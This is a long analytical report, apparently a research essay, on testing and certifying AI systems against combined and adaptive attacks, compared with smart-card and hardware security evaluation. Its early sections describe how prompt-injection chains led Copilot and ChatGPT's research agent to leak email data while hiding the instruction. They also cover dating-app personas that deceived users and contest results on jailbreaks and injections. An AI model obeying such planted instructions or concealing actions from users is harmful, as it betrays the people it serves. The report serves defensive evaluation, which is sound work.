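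- Copilot normally named the emails it had used, but it obeyed an instruction not to mention this one.

The researchers built the attack up in stages. The table shows how much each stage achieved.

| What the attack used | Result |
|---|---|
| An email that passed the classifier | Copilot obeyed, but the data had no way out |
| The same, with a link that the filter missed | Data leaked if the employee clicked |
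| The same, with an image in place of the link | The browser blocked the image |
| The same, through an approved SharePoint service | Data leaked if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site |
| The same, through an approved Teams service | Data leaked without a click |

A thorough tester could have found the weakness in each safeguard separately, but would have had more trouble seeing that it mattered. A link filter that misses one format looks like a minor bug to anyone who trusts the classifier to stop malicious emails. A tester who sent standard attacks through the whole product might also have missed the problem because, as Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak*, the classifier would have flagged a crude email that told Copilot to ignore its instructions. Even the full chain received different severity scores, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US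 National Vulnerability Database, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

A year later, the security company Varonis found another chain of three flaws in the same product, described in *SearchLeak* (2026). A link to Copilot's search page could carry instructions that Copilot would follow. The browser loaded images while Copilot was still writing, before a filter made the reply safe. An approved Bing service would fetch outside addresses. The attack needed all three flaws and one click from the victim.

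A tester who inspected only finished replies would have found them safe, because the filter had already run by then. Repeating the EchoLeak attack after Microsoft's fix wouldn't have revealed the Bing problem either, although Bing was already on the list of approved addresses that Ravia published in 2025. The tester would have had to check every approved service for the same behaviour.

These cases show that widely used products had weaknesses that attackers could chain together, but they don't show that criminals did so. Security companies that sell protection against such attacks found both chains. Microsoft reported no known use of EchoLeak against customers, and Varonis describes no victims of SearchLeak.

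Some of these attacks leave few traces, so the lack of known victims is weaker evidence than it may seem. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, in which a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's research agent send out private data from a Gmail inbox. The attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. The request that sent the data came from the agent's own servers, so the victim's employer might have had no record of it.

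### Misuse caught in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In several of them, attackers used methods that researchers had already tried in the laboratory.

A studio based in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. The apps promised that everyone on them was human, and in two weeks these personas talked to at least 25,000 users. Models from other providers suggested replies for paid human workers and made profile pictures. Each conversation with Claude looked like ordinary role-play. The operators instructed the personas never to admit they were automated, but a harmless role-playing app might do that too. To recognize the deception, even a tester who read all the conversations together would have needed to know what the apps told their users.

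Attackers also combined models. One platform for biology researchers sent requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's more permissive model. A test of Claude alone would have correctly found that it refused, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues on combinations of safe models. (Anthropic doesn't claim that the researchers intended harm.)

Some attackers searched for weaknesses systematically. An AI lab that wanted to copy Claude's reasoning sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting it. Most failed, and the lab used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. An average over those requests would have made Claude look resistant. Separately, Russian spies used AI agents to rebuild their malware each time a security product detected it, until it went unnoticed.

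Other attackers used simpler methods. A researcher working on dangerous strains of bird flu used two of Anthropic's weaker models, which had fewer safeguards than the stronger ones. A simple test of each model could have found that gap. The hackers mostly used familiar methods, such as stealing passwords and exploiting unpatched software, and AI made their work faster and cheaper.

Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 and concluded that orchestration, not technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones.

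### Why incident reports can't give a rate

Anthropic says its published cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. It sees only what people do with its own models, so if an attacker divides the work among several providers, Anthropic may see only a part that looks harmless.

These two kinds of selection can bias the recorded share of combined attacks in opposite directions. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a chatbot, 900 with simple attacks and 100 with combined ones. If the provider catches half of the simple attacks and a tenth of the combined ones, it has 450 simple cases and ten combined ones. Combined attacks then make up about 2% of its cases, compared with 10% of all the attacks. If it publishes the ten most interesting cases, all ten may be combined attacks.

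The numbers are invented, but readers of real incident reports cannot correct for either effect. The espionage group is an example of the first effect. Its agents sustained several operations per second at their peak, and a slower, quieter group might have gone unnoticed.

### A password game

Contests avoid part of this problem because the organizers record failed attacks as well as successful ones. In *Gandalf*, an online game run by the security company Lakera, players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a password. Success is easy to judge because players must enter the right password to move on. For *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players over about five weeks in late 2024.

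Three of the levels tested different defences. One searched messages for forbidden text, another used a second model to look for malicious behaviour, and the third gave the chatbot detailed instructions about what not to reveal. The final level used all three together. Everyone who reached it had already beaten each defence separately, but only 2.9% to 6.4% of them beat the combination, depending on the chatbot's task. Separate tests would therefore have made the combined system look much weaker than it was, at least against these players, although some of those who didn't beat it may have got bored and stopped.

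Pfister and colleagues also sent the last prompt from each session to all three defences. Only 14.5% of the attacks were blocked by all three, which they take as a sign that the defences catch different attacks. That inference is reasonable, but the figure doesn't show how many attacks got past all three.

Looking at a player's whole session also helped. The researchers estimate that locking players out after three blocked prompts would have stopped 75% of the attacks that none of the defences caught. However, players who knew about the lockout might have been more careful. A strict limit would also lock out some innocent users. The game involved only passwords and older OpenAI models, so the figures may not apply to other systems.

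### Contests against AI agents

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan ran a much larger contest with the UK AI Security Institute, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Players tried to make AI agents break their rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a successor, first held in late 2025 and limited to prompt injections. In most of its scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent also hid it from the user.

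| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | About 3.2% |

Few attempts succeeded, but the attacks worked against every model. In the spring contest, every model failed repeatedly on every type of rule-breaking. In the later contest, Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with attacks succeeding in 0.5% of attempts, but players beat it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, at 8.5%, and players beat it in all 37. It took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but nearly half of those didn't count as successes because it didn't meet the other conditions, such as hiding the attack.

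Attacks succeeded much more often when attackers could make several attempts. The organizers of the spring contest selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models. With one attempt per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and with ten attempts most models did so in nearly all of them. These attacks had already worked on at least one model, so an attacker starting from nothing would need more attempts.

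In the later contest, successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts and showed no sign of levelling off. The organizers removed only exact duplicates, so a player could score many times with small variations on one attack, and the steady rise doesn't show that players kept finding new weaknesses. The largest group of near-identical attacks succeeded 63 times, across 21 scenarios and nine models.

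How well an attack transferred depended on which model it had first beaten. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked only 1% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never against Opus. Opus would therefore have had a perfect score on a test built from the Qwen attacks.

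The later contest was a narrow test in some respects. Players could learn from one attempt to the next, but each attack used a single source of text and the agent had a single turn to respond, so an attacker couldn't plant instructions in two places or react halfway through a conversation. But players could see the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages real attackers rarely have. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability. That seems too strong, because the rates also depend on the players' skill, and a team of experts might do better.

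Gray Swan has since repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a larger bug bounty that followed. Its participants attack agent software already in commercial use, which should be closer to real conditions.

Even so, contest players have unusual incentives. The spring 2025 prizes rewarded the number of successes, speed and being the first to break a model, so players had reason to look for new weaknesses and to reuse them as often as possible. They faced no penalty for a failed attempt, while a real attacker might lose an account. The success rates also cover only attempted attacks. To estimate how often an assistant will be compromised in ordinary use, an operator also needs to know how many of the emails and web pages the assistant reads contain attacks, which no contest measures.

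## What existing certificates and benchmarks claim

A buyer who can't run contests or experiments has to rely on a certificate, a grade or an auditor's report. These can imply much stronger evidence than the tests provide, even when the organisations that design the tests are frank about their limits.

### The 2024 leakage standard

ISO/IEC 17825 is the standard for leakage tests on cryptographic hardware. The tests in its 2016 edition missed small leaks and raised far too many false alarms. The second edition, *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules* (2024), has a new introduction about how much assurance a pass provides.

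ISO/IEC writes there that the method does not ensure coverage of all possible attacks. A pass gives "reasonable" confidence, which means low to medium assurance. The method can't give high assurance because the laboratory observes the device only from outside, so the tests can't take account of how its designer built the masking.

The standard focuses on first-order attacks and doesn't require laboratories to test for higher-order ones. A masked chip that leaks only when an attacker combines two readings could therefore pass, as it could under the 2016 edition.

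The introduction lists other limits. The tests look for leaks only while the device performs the tested operations, so they can miss a key that leaks as it moves between parts of a chip. An attacker with more resources than the laboratory may succeed with the same attacks. Each application needs its own extra assessment, including one for traffic analysis, the kind of eavesdropping that reveals chatbot topics.

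These limits are reasonable for what ISO/IEC calls a "push-button" test with moderate costs. Laboratories use the standard to check devices for security levels 3 and 4, the top two of four levels in a related standard. But a buyer who sees "level 4" could easily assume the chip had passed the hardest leakage tests available, when this part of the evaluation offers medium assurance at best.

### Rating an attack on a smart card

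Common Criteria is an international system for certifying security products. A laboratory evaluates the product, and a certification body checks the work and issues the certificate. When the product is a smart card, the laboratory attacks it and rates how much effort each successful attack would take. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft from the EU's cybersecurity agency, explains the rating.

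The evaluator scores each attack twice, once for creating it and once for repeating it on another card. Both scores count time, expertise, secret knowledge of the product, the number of cards needed, and equipment. The evaluator assumes that whoever repeats the attack has a script from the first attacker, so repeating it often takes less skill.

Suppose an expert spends three weeks developing an attack that exploits a card's power consumption, using design documents that the manufacturer shares under a confidentiality agreement. The expert needs fewer than ten cards and a €50,000 oscilloscope. A less skilled attacker can then follow the expert's script in four days with similar equipment.

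| Factor | Creating the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a month: 3 | Under a week: 4 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted: 2 | None beyond the script: 0 |
| Access to cards | Fewer than ten: 0 | Fewer than ten: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialized: 3 | Specialized: 4 |
| Total | 13 | 10 |

The attack scores 23 points. A card gets no rating if an attack scores 15 or less. A score of 16 to 20 means the card resists attackers with basic potential, 21 to 24 means enhanced-basic, 25 to 30 means moderate, and 31 or more means high. This card therefore resists attackers with enhanced-basic potential, unless the laboratory finds an easier attack. The same attack would score 31 if each phase took more than a month and the second attacker also had to be an expert.

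Some attacks get a high rating without reaching 31 points because they wouldn't be practical. An attack that takes a week is useless if the bank cancels a lost card's keys within days, but one that takes a year may still be worthwhile if every card shares one key.

Evaluators can find weak spots faster by using special copies of the card with some protections switched off, or with a key they already know. They then work out the points twice, once for what they did (with extra points for having the special copies) and once for what an attacker without the copies would need, and usually count the lower total.

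The method also covers combined attacks. ENISA describes attacks that combine readings taken at different moments, or that combine power readings with radio emissions. An attacker can also recover part of a key from power readings and guess the rest. The evaluator must consider these methods but doesn't have to carry out every one. They rate the attack as a whole, not its separate steps.

Testing a new chip takes about three person-months, and evaluators often estimate the effort needed to repeat an attack instead of repeating it. The developer can challenge the points before certification, and the certification body decides if the developer and evaluators can't agree.

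The scale handles longer chains of weaknesses less well. GlobalPlatform is an industry body that sets standards for secure chips and for protected areas of phone processors. In *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, O'Donoghue (2026), who chairs its attack experts, lists "multi-part attacks not really considered" among the method's problems. One example is an attack that used four vulnerabilities to take control of the protected area of a Qualcomm processor. Finding and using each one scored only six to eight points.

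ENISA's rules count time for the whole attack but use only the highest level of expertise and equipment. If one expert with an ordinary computer took two months to find and use all four flaws, I calculate that this phase would score 11 points, only a few more than one flaw scored alone. Adding the four separate scores would give 24 to 32, but that would also be wrong, since one expert can do all four steps. The rating reflects little of how hard it is to find four flaws that work together.

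An evaluator who found only one of the four might also have dismissed it. O'Donoghue notes that most vulnerabilities turn out not to be exploitable, but almost every successful remote attack on these protected areas uses several vulnerabilities.

### Who keeps the list of attacks

Card makers, laboratories and certification bodies work together on the list of attacks that evaluators must consider, and revise it as new attacks appear. They meet in two groups, the International Security Certification Initiative and the JIL Hardware Attacks Subgroup (JHAS). The list is a minimum, and laboratories are also supposed to look for new attacks.

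The groups also help to keep ratings consistent. Under the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), the text behind ENISA's version, a new attack's rating at first includes points for the time and expertise that went into developing it. Those points no longer count once a certification body decides that the attack is mature and JHAS agrees on a common date.

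An unchanged card can therefore lose its rating. If all three weeks and all the expertise in the example had gone into inventing the attack, the attack's total would later fall from 23 to 15, too low for the card to earn a rating. A buyer needs to know both the card's rating and when the laboratory tested it.

Part of this knowledge is confidential. ENISA publishes only a general outline of each attack and refers readers to the certification bodies for details. GlobalPlatform's experts keep their own catalogue, and members must sign a confidentiality agreement to take part.

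Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the list lacks an important attack, or whether a laboratory tried the difficult ones. Card makers also help write the list that evaluators use to test their products. But publishing the full instructions would help criminals attack cards already in use, and companies might share less about their own weaknesses. I think these risks justify keeping the instructions secret, but they don't justify hiding which kinds of attack a laboratory tried on a certified card.

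### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

AI has no equally established certificate, but it has benchmarks that give grades. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models for MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. They sent 264 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of harm, such as violent crime and privacy violations, first plainly and then in versions disguised with known jailbreak techniques.

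Every test consists of one text prompt and one reply, and the model has no memory of earlier prompts. The benchmark excludes images, agents that use tools, and adaptive attacks over several turns. The researchers chose settings for each attack by trying them on three models, one of which they also graded. They did not revise the attacks in response to replies during the test. The results therefore can't show how a model handles the conversations and repeated attempts that often defeated models in other tests.

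A group of language models scores each reply from 0 to 2 on two scales. One measures whether the reply treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and the other measures whether it gives useful help with it. For most kinds of harm, a reply counts as unsafe if it scores 2 on either scale. A reply that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it therefore counts as unsafe.

Across all the systems, 11.08% of replies to plain requests were unsafe, compared with 18.65% of replies to disguised ones. Maple and colleagues call this difference of 7.57 percentage points the Resilience Gap. Among the disguised requests, role-play and template attacks succeeded 35.7% of the time, while attacks that encoded the text or used unusual characters succeeded less than 15% of the time.

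Three large models gave fewer unsafe replies to disguised requests than to plain ones. The models may have recognized the disguise or failed to understand it, and the judges may also have misread the replies. Anyone can send a plain request, so the rate of unsafe replies to plain requests is a better guide to the risk for these models.

When the researchers compared the judges' verdicts with human labels, the judges had missed 16.4% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. These error rates can't apply to the whole benchmark, because judges that erred this often would report a failure rate of at least 37.9% for any system, and the measured average under attack was only 18.65%. The replies that people labelled were presumably harder to judge than most. Readers therefore can't use the published error rates to correct the scores.

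The top grade, "Excellent", requires a system to fail, by giving an unsafe reply, at most 0.1% of the time. The other grades compare each system with a reference model. "Very Good" means at most half the reference model's failure rate, so if the reference model fails 20% of the time, a system that fails 10% of the time is "Very Good".

Maple and colleagues call their work a design study, meant to show which parts of the benchmark need improvement. They say that their failure rates are not precise estimates but that the judges are stable enough for relative grades. The evidence mostly supports this modest claim, though judge errors that differ between systems could distort the grades. Maple and colleagues also describe a resilient system as one that seldom gives harmful replies even to emerging jailbreaks. The benchmark can't establish resilience to emerging jailbreaks because it uses only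 known kinds of attack.

### Official guidance on AI safeguards

In *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) advises developers to first state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop. Developers then describe the safeguards, collect evidence, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether all this is enough. The evidence can come from attacks on all the safeguards together, attacks on individual safeguards, or fixed sets of prompts, so a developer can follow the advice without running a combined or adaptive test.

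In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, against the best-defended systems.

NIST's guidance on automated benchmarks and the NAAIMES guide that builds on it don't require such tests either. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the guide's main topics, which include choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and measuring a model's full abilities, but not combined or adaptive attacks.

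A technical report from the research organisation GovAI, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether these safeguards work or to compare them across models.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It has to connect test results to the harm that people want to prevent. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, imagine a developer that asks a team to attack an AI assistant and estimates how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer then uses this estimate in a mathematical model of how much the assistant would help people who want to do harm. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* is meant to make safeguard tests more useful for decisions.

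Suppose 1,000 people a year would try to misuse an assistant, but only 20 would keep trying for 100 hours. If breaking the safeguards takes 100 hours, the developer can argue that the safeguards stop the other 980. But if a combined attack takes only ten hours, and 300 people would try for that long, the safeguards stop only 700. These numbers are invented to show how heavily the developer's argument depends on the estimate of how much effort an attack takes.

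A safety case therefore needs tests with attackers who combine methods and adapt whenever real attackers would do so. If the developer tests each safeguard separately, the safety case also needs evidence about how often the safeguards fail together. Writing down the assumptions about attackers and joint failures makes them easier to challenge but doesn't prove them.

### Legal duties and outside auditors

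The EU's AI Act legally requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, and to carry out and document adversarial testing. It does not require the attackers in those tests to adapt or combine channels. Companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. The code calls for safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. A serious test of those safeguards would use adaptive attackers, but a company might argue that a fixed list of jailbreaks is enough.

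METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published their own safety policies and compares those policies. The policies in METR's original 2024 review all set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons. These thresholds concern what a model can do, so a buyer can't use them to judge how hard its safeguards are to break.

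The United States relies on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026. It calls for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks, but El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that it seems to have no legal force. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* adds that the government's AI task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

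The companies have since agreed to deadlines, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each will hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Reuters mentions no required test method. An auditor could attack the models or only check that a company follows its own procedures, and the two kinds of audit would support very different claims.

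### How strong the claims are

The table shows the strongest claim that each scheme's minimum requirements can support. "Weakest" means a claim only about what the tests did or didn't find.

| Scheme | Combined attacks | Adaptive attacks | Strength of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17825:2024 | Not required | Not required | Weakest |
| Common Criteria for smart cards | Evaluator must consider them | Evaluator adapts attacks to the card | Effort-bounded |
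| MLCommons benchmark | Some techniques within one prompt | Excluded | Weakest |
| NIST and NAAIMES guidance | Not required | Not required | Weakest |
| AISI's safeguard principles | Optional | Optional | Weakest |
| Safety cases based on attacker effort | Needed if attackers would use them | Needed if attackers would use them | Effort-bounded |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Not specified | Adversarial testing required, but not clearly adaptive | Weakest |
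| US accord | Not specified | Not specified | Weakest at most |

A developer that does more than the minimum, for example by following AISI's principles and using skilled attackers with a stated budget, can make an effort-bounded claim. None of the schemes offers a class-wide guarantee.

The smart card scheme comes closest to what an AI certifier would need, but its points don't suit chatbots. Suppose an expert takes three weeks to develop a jailbreak on an ordinary computer, and anyone can then paste it into a chatbot. Creating it scores 9 points and repeating it scores 2, and the total of 11 earns no rating. If the expert needed more than four months, the total would be 14, which still earns no rating, so a chatbot that resists an expert for four months gets the same result as one that the expert breaks in an hour.

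## What a battery of tests would need to cover

Suppose a company wants an effort-bounded certificate, like a smart card's, for an AI agent that reads an employee's email and can send messages. The agent, its test results and the prices below are invented.

### The claim and the attack budget

Testers have to narrow the claim that the agent "is secure" before they can test it, for example to the claim that an outsider who can only send emails can't make the agent send confidential data out of the company.

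The certifier then sets the attack budget. The attacker may practise for two weeks on their own copy of the agent, then send five emails to one employee. They know how the defences work and can use any public tool, but they can't see inside the language model.

The claim needs more testing the more emails the attacker can send. Showing that the attacker's chance of success is below about 5% takes roughly 300 trials of each attack without a success if the attacker can send five emails, and nearly 6,000 if the attacker can send 100. The claim also covers only one mailbox, because someone who sends five emails to each of 1,000 employees gets 5,000 attempts.

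The certifier must also record exactly what the testers tested. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 272 studies and argues that an attack success rate applies to one combination of model, attack, defence, prompts and judge, rather than to an attack or a defence alone.

### Channels, defences and harms

Next, the certifier lists every route by which an attacker could influence the agent. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, provides a useful checklist. It divides an agent into seven layers: the underlying model, planning, memory, tools, other agents, outside suppliers and oversight. It also sorts attacks by how they unfold over time. They can work within one reply, within one session or across sessions, or they can come from the model's training. (The last group includes harmful behaviour that no particular input sets off.)

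This makes 28 combinations of layer and timing. Chu found no published defence for seven of them, and three of those seven have documented attacks. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests attacks that carry over from one session to another. For the email agent, such an attack could be a message that leaves a false note in the agent's memory and changes what it does weeks later. Chu classified the papers alone and searched mainly academic databases, so companies may have defences that Chu missed.

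The email agent has four defences: a filter on incoming text, the model's own training, a rule about who may receive which files, and a check on outgoing messages. It could cause harms such as leaking data or sending fraudulent messages in the employee's name, but the claim covers only leaks. The certifier chooses eight factors with five settings each.

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Location of the instruction | Email body, attachment, linked page, calendar invitation, agent's memory |
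| Apparent sender | Stranger, colleague, manager, supplier, automated service |
| Data the attacker wants | Passwords, customer records, contracts, salaries, private emails |
| Way out | Reply, forwarded email, new email, chat message, link |
| Disguise | None, routine business wording, foreign language, encoded text, text in an image |
| Employee's request | Summarize, reply, schedule, find a file, work through a to-do list |
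| Spread | One email, two on one day, a long thread, two a week apart, two senders |
| Employee's approval | For every message, for outside recipients, for new recipients, for attachments, never |

### One factor at a time

The simplest plan starts from a baseline, such as a plain instruction in an email from a stranger, and changes one factor at a time. Each of the eight factors has four other settings, so the plan takes 33 tests including the baseline, or 9,900 trials at 300 per test.

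The plan will probably catch any single setting that makes the baseline attack work at least 1% of the time. But it never combines two unusual settings, such as an attachment with text hidden in an image. The eight factors form 28 pairs, each with 25 combinations of settings, for a total of 700 combinations. The 33 tests cover 252 of them, or 36%.

### Covering arrays

Testing all 5⁸ = 390,625 full combinations would take about 117 million trials, which would cost almost $6 million at five cents a trial.

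Software testers avoid most of this work with a covering array, a set of tests that includes every combination of a chosen size at least once. In an example from NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (2010), three switches can be set in eight ways, but four tests cover every pair of settings.

| Test | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Switch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
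| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs of settings. Fewer tests are needed because each one covers three pairs at once. But no test has all three switches on, so the tests would miss a fault that needs all three.

Each test of the email agent sets all eight factors, so it covers 28 pairs of settings. Two factors with five settings each have 25 combinations, and a test can cover only one of them, so covering every pair takes at least 25 tests, or 7,500 trials at 300 per test. Eight factors require a few more tests than that. *Combinatorial Testing*, a reference chapter, reports that 45 tests can cover all pairs for 20 factors with five settings each. If a tester drops 12 of those factors, the same 45 tests still cover all pairs of the other eight, so the email agent needs at most 13,500 trials, which would cost $675.

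One-at-a-time testing therefore saves very few tests here. Its 33 tests cover about a third of the pairs, while 45 or fewer can cover them all. Its main advantage is that the tester can tell right away which setting caused a failure. When a test in a covering array fails, the tester has to change the settings back one by one to find out which ones caused the failure.

Covering larger combinations takes more tests. The eight factors have 7,000 triples of settings, and covering them all takes at least 125 tests, or 37,500 trials. The pair design's 45 tests also cover some triples, but at most 36% of them, because each test contains only 56. According to NIST, the number of tests generally grows slowly with the number of factors but exponentially with the size of the combinations.

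A tester with an existing set of tests doesn't have to start again. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, describes how to measure what share of the pairs, triples or larger combinations a set covers.

### How many conditions a failure needs

Testing every pair of conditions is enough only if failures rarely need three or more. NIST collected data on this from several kinds of ordinary software. The table shows the share of known failures that tests of combinations of each size could trigger.

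| Conditions needed | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database | Network security | Aircraft collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% | Not reported |
| Up to two | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% | 53% |
| Up to three | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% | 74% |
| Up to four | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% | 89% |
| Up to five | 100% | 99% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
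| Up to six | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Researchers planted the errors in the collision avoidance software, while the other failures occurred naturally. In a separate set of 3,045 flaws that let attackers make a service unavailable, 93% needed only one condition to trigger them, and none needed more than three.

These figures strongly support testing pairs and triples, because one-at-a-time tests would have missed 83% of the network security failures. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls tests of all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", but says they can't guarantee finding every defect.

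An AI certifier should be more cautious for three reasons. First, the table includes only failures that someone found, and a failure that needs seven conditions is hard to find. Second, NIST suggests that testing removes the simple failures first, so the remaining ones tend to need more conditions. This may be true of a chatbot whose developer has already fixed every known single-prompt attack. Third, most of these software bugs were accidental, whereas an attacker can deliberately build a backdoor with five keys.

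*M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) provides direct evidence from AI models. Wan and Wang asked four vision-language models 1,500 questions about pictures, then damaged the pictures (for example by blurring them), the questions (for example with typing errors), or both. Each question had 40 versions with one kind of damage and 400 with damage to both the picture and the question. The two Qwen models answered 540 and 658 questions correctly in both the original form and all 40 single-damage versions. They then answered between 26% and 29% of those questions wrongly in at least one of the 400 combined versions, even though they got fewer than 0.6% of the combined versions wrong.

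Some of this gap may arise because the models had ten times as many chances to fail. But in each case the models had passed with the same damaged picture alone and with the same damaged question alone. When the researchers repeated the failed tests, about 90% failed again, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

Covering arrays did surprisingly badly in this study, finding 53% to 57% of the vulnerable questions with 25 combined tests per question. Testing the strongest damage first found 65% to 68%. The failures often depended on a particular combination of four factors: the kind and strength of damage to the picture, and the kind and strength of damage to the text. These models were small and the damage was accidental, so the percentages don't apply to attacks on an email agent, but the results do show that covering every pair can miss many failures.

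### Sequences and missing channels

The email agent's covering array can miss dangerous combinations for other reasons too. A dangerous pair may work only when the other six factors don't interfere, and jailbreak techniques often interfere with each other. Each setting also covers many possible messages. For example, an attacker can try thousands of versions of "routine business wording", which is a single entry in the table.

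An adaptive attacker with five choices at each of ten steps has almost 10 million possible sequences of messages. A covering array fixes its messages in advance, so it can't reproduce the attacker's reasoning. Adding "adaptive" as a factor wouldn't solve this, because the outcome depends on how well the attacker adapts.

The most serious gap is a channel that nobody listed. If the agent can also read comments in shared documents, testers could cover all 700 pairs without testing a single comment. Coverage measures only the share of listed items that were tested, and the coverage questions that Whitnall and Oswald ask about chips are partly a way to check the list itself.

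The certifier therefore adds people and programs that adapt their attacks. Each team gets the full two weeks, a copy of the agent and a description of the agent's defences. It also gets the results of the earlier tests, so it can start from attacks that nearly worked. Some teams should attack in fresh sessions and others in continuing ones, since a longer memory can help the defender. The testers then try each team's best attack on an untouched copy of the agent.

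If a team has a 50% chance of breaking a weak agent, the chance that five independent teams all fail is about 3%. If each has only a 20% chance, all five will fail about a third of the time. The certifier therefore has to measure how capable the teams are.

### Checking the judges

Software can check the claim about leaks. Testers put unique fake records in the mailbox, then search for them in everything the agent sends. This search could miss a record that the agent paraphrases or encodes, so people should also read a sample of the messages.

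Harms that need a language model as judge are harder to test for. Stanford AIMS Lab gives a formula for the success rate that a judge will report: the true success rate times the share of successes it catches, plus the failure rate times the share of failures it wrongly flags. Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of successes but wrongly flags 2% of failures. It will report a 2.9% success rate, and about two-thirds of its reported successes will be mistakes. With so few reported successes, people can check every one, plus a sample of the attacks the judge marked as failures.

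The judge's instructions can also affect its verdicts. Hong and colleagues found that one widely used judge can give different verdicts on the same reply, depending on how they described the harmful behaviour it should look for.

### Planted flaws

The positive controls come before the real tests. Someone outside the test team plants flaws in copies of the agent and checks how many the team finds.

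Some of the flaws should need two conditions. For example, one copy might leak a fake record only when a harmless marker word appears in an email and a second appears in its attachment. A battery that finds every one-condition flaw but misses this one doesn't support a claim about combinations, however many trials it contains. Flaws that need a particular sequence of messages test the adaptive teams in the same way.

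If the team finds 18 of 20 planted flaws, the detection rate is 90%, but with so few flaws the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. In NIST's data, the planted errors needed more conditions to trigger them than most of the natural failures did.

Testers also need negative controls to measure false alarms. They can send ordinary emails through the same process and count how often it reports an attack.

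### Switching defences off

Turning off all four defences is another positive control. If the known attacks fail even then, their failure with the defences on is not evidence that the defences work. Hong and colleagues found that attacks can have a low success rate because the model fails to carry out a disguised request, rather than because it recognizes the danger. In some cases, adding a defence turned a safe reply into a harmful one.

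The testers should then switch the defences off one at a time to see which ones matter and what happens if one breaks. Four defences give only 16 on-and-off combinations, so the testers can also try them all.

Luo and Han did much of this for chatbots in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (September 2026), which covers 19 attacks and 15 defences. They selected five strong attacks, tested them against combinations of defences, and measured the average percentage by which each combination cut attack success on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Their results for four output filters show what each filter adds to the others.

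| Output filters | Cut in attack success |
|---|---|
| All four | 87.6% |
| Without YuFeng-XGuard | 86.7% |
| Without GuardReasoner | 84.6% |
| Without Llama Guard | 83.2% |
| Without WildGuard | 79.0% |

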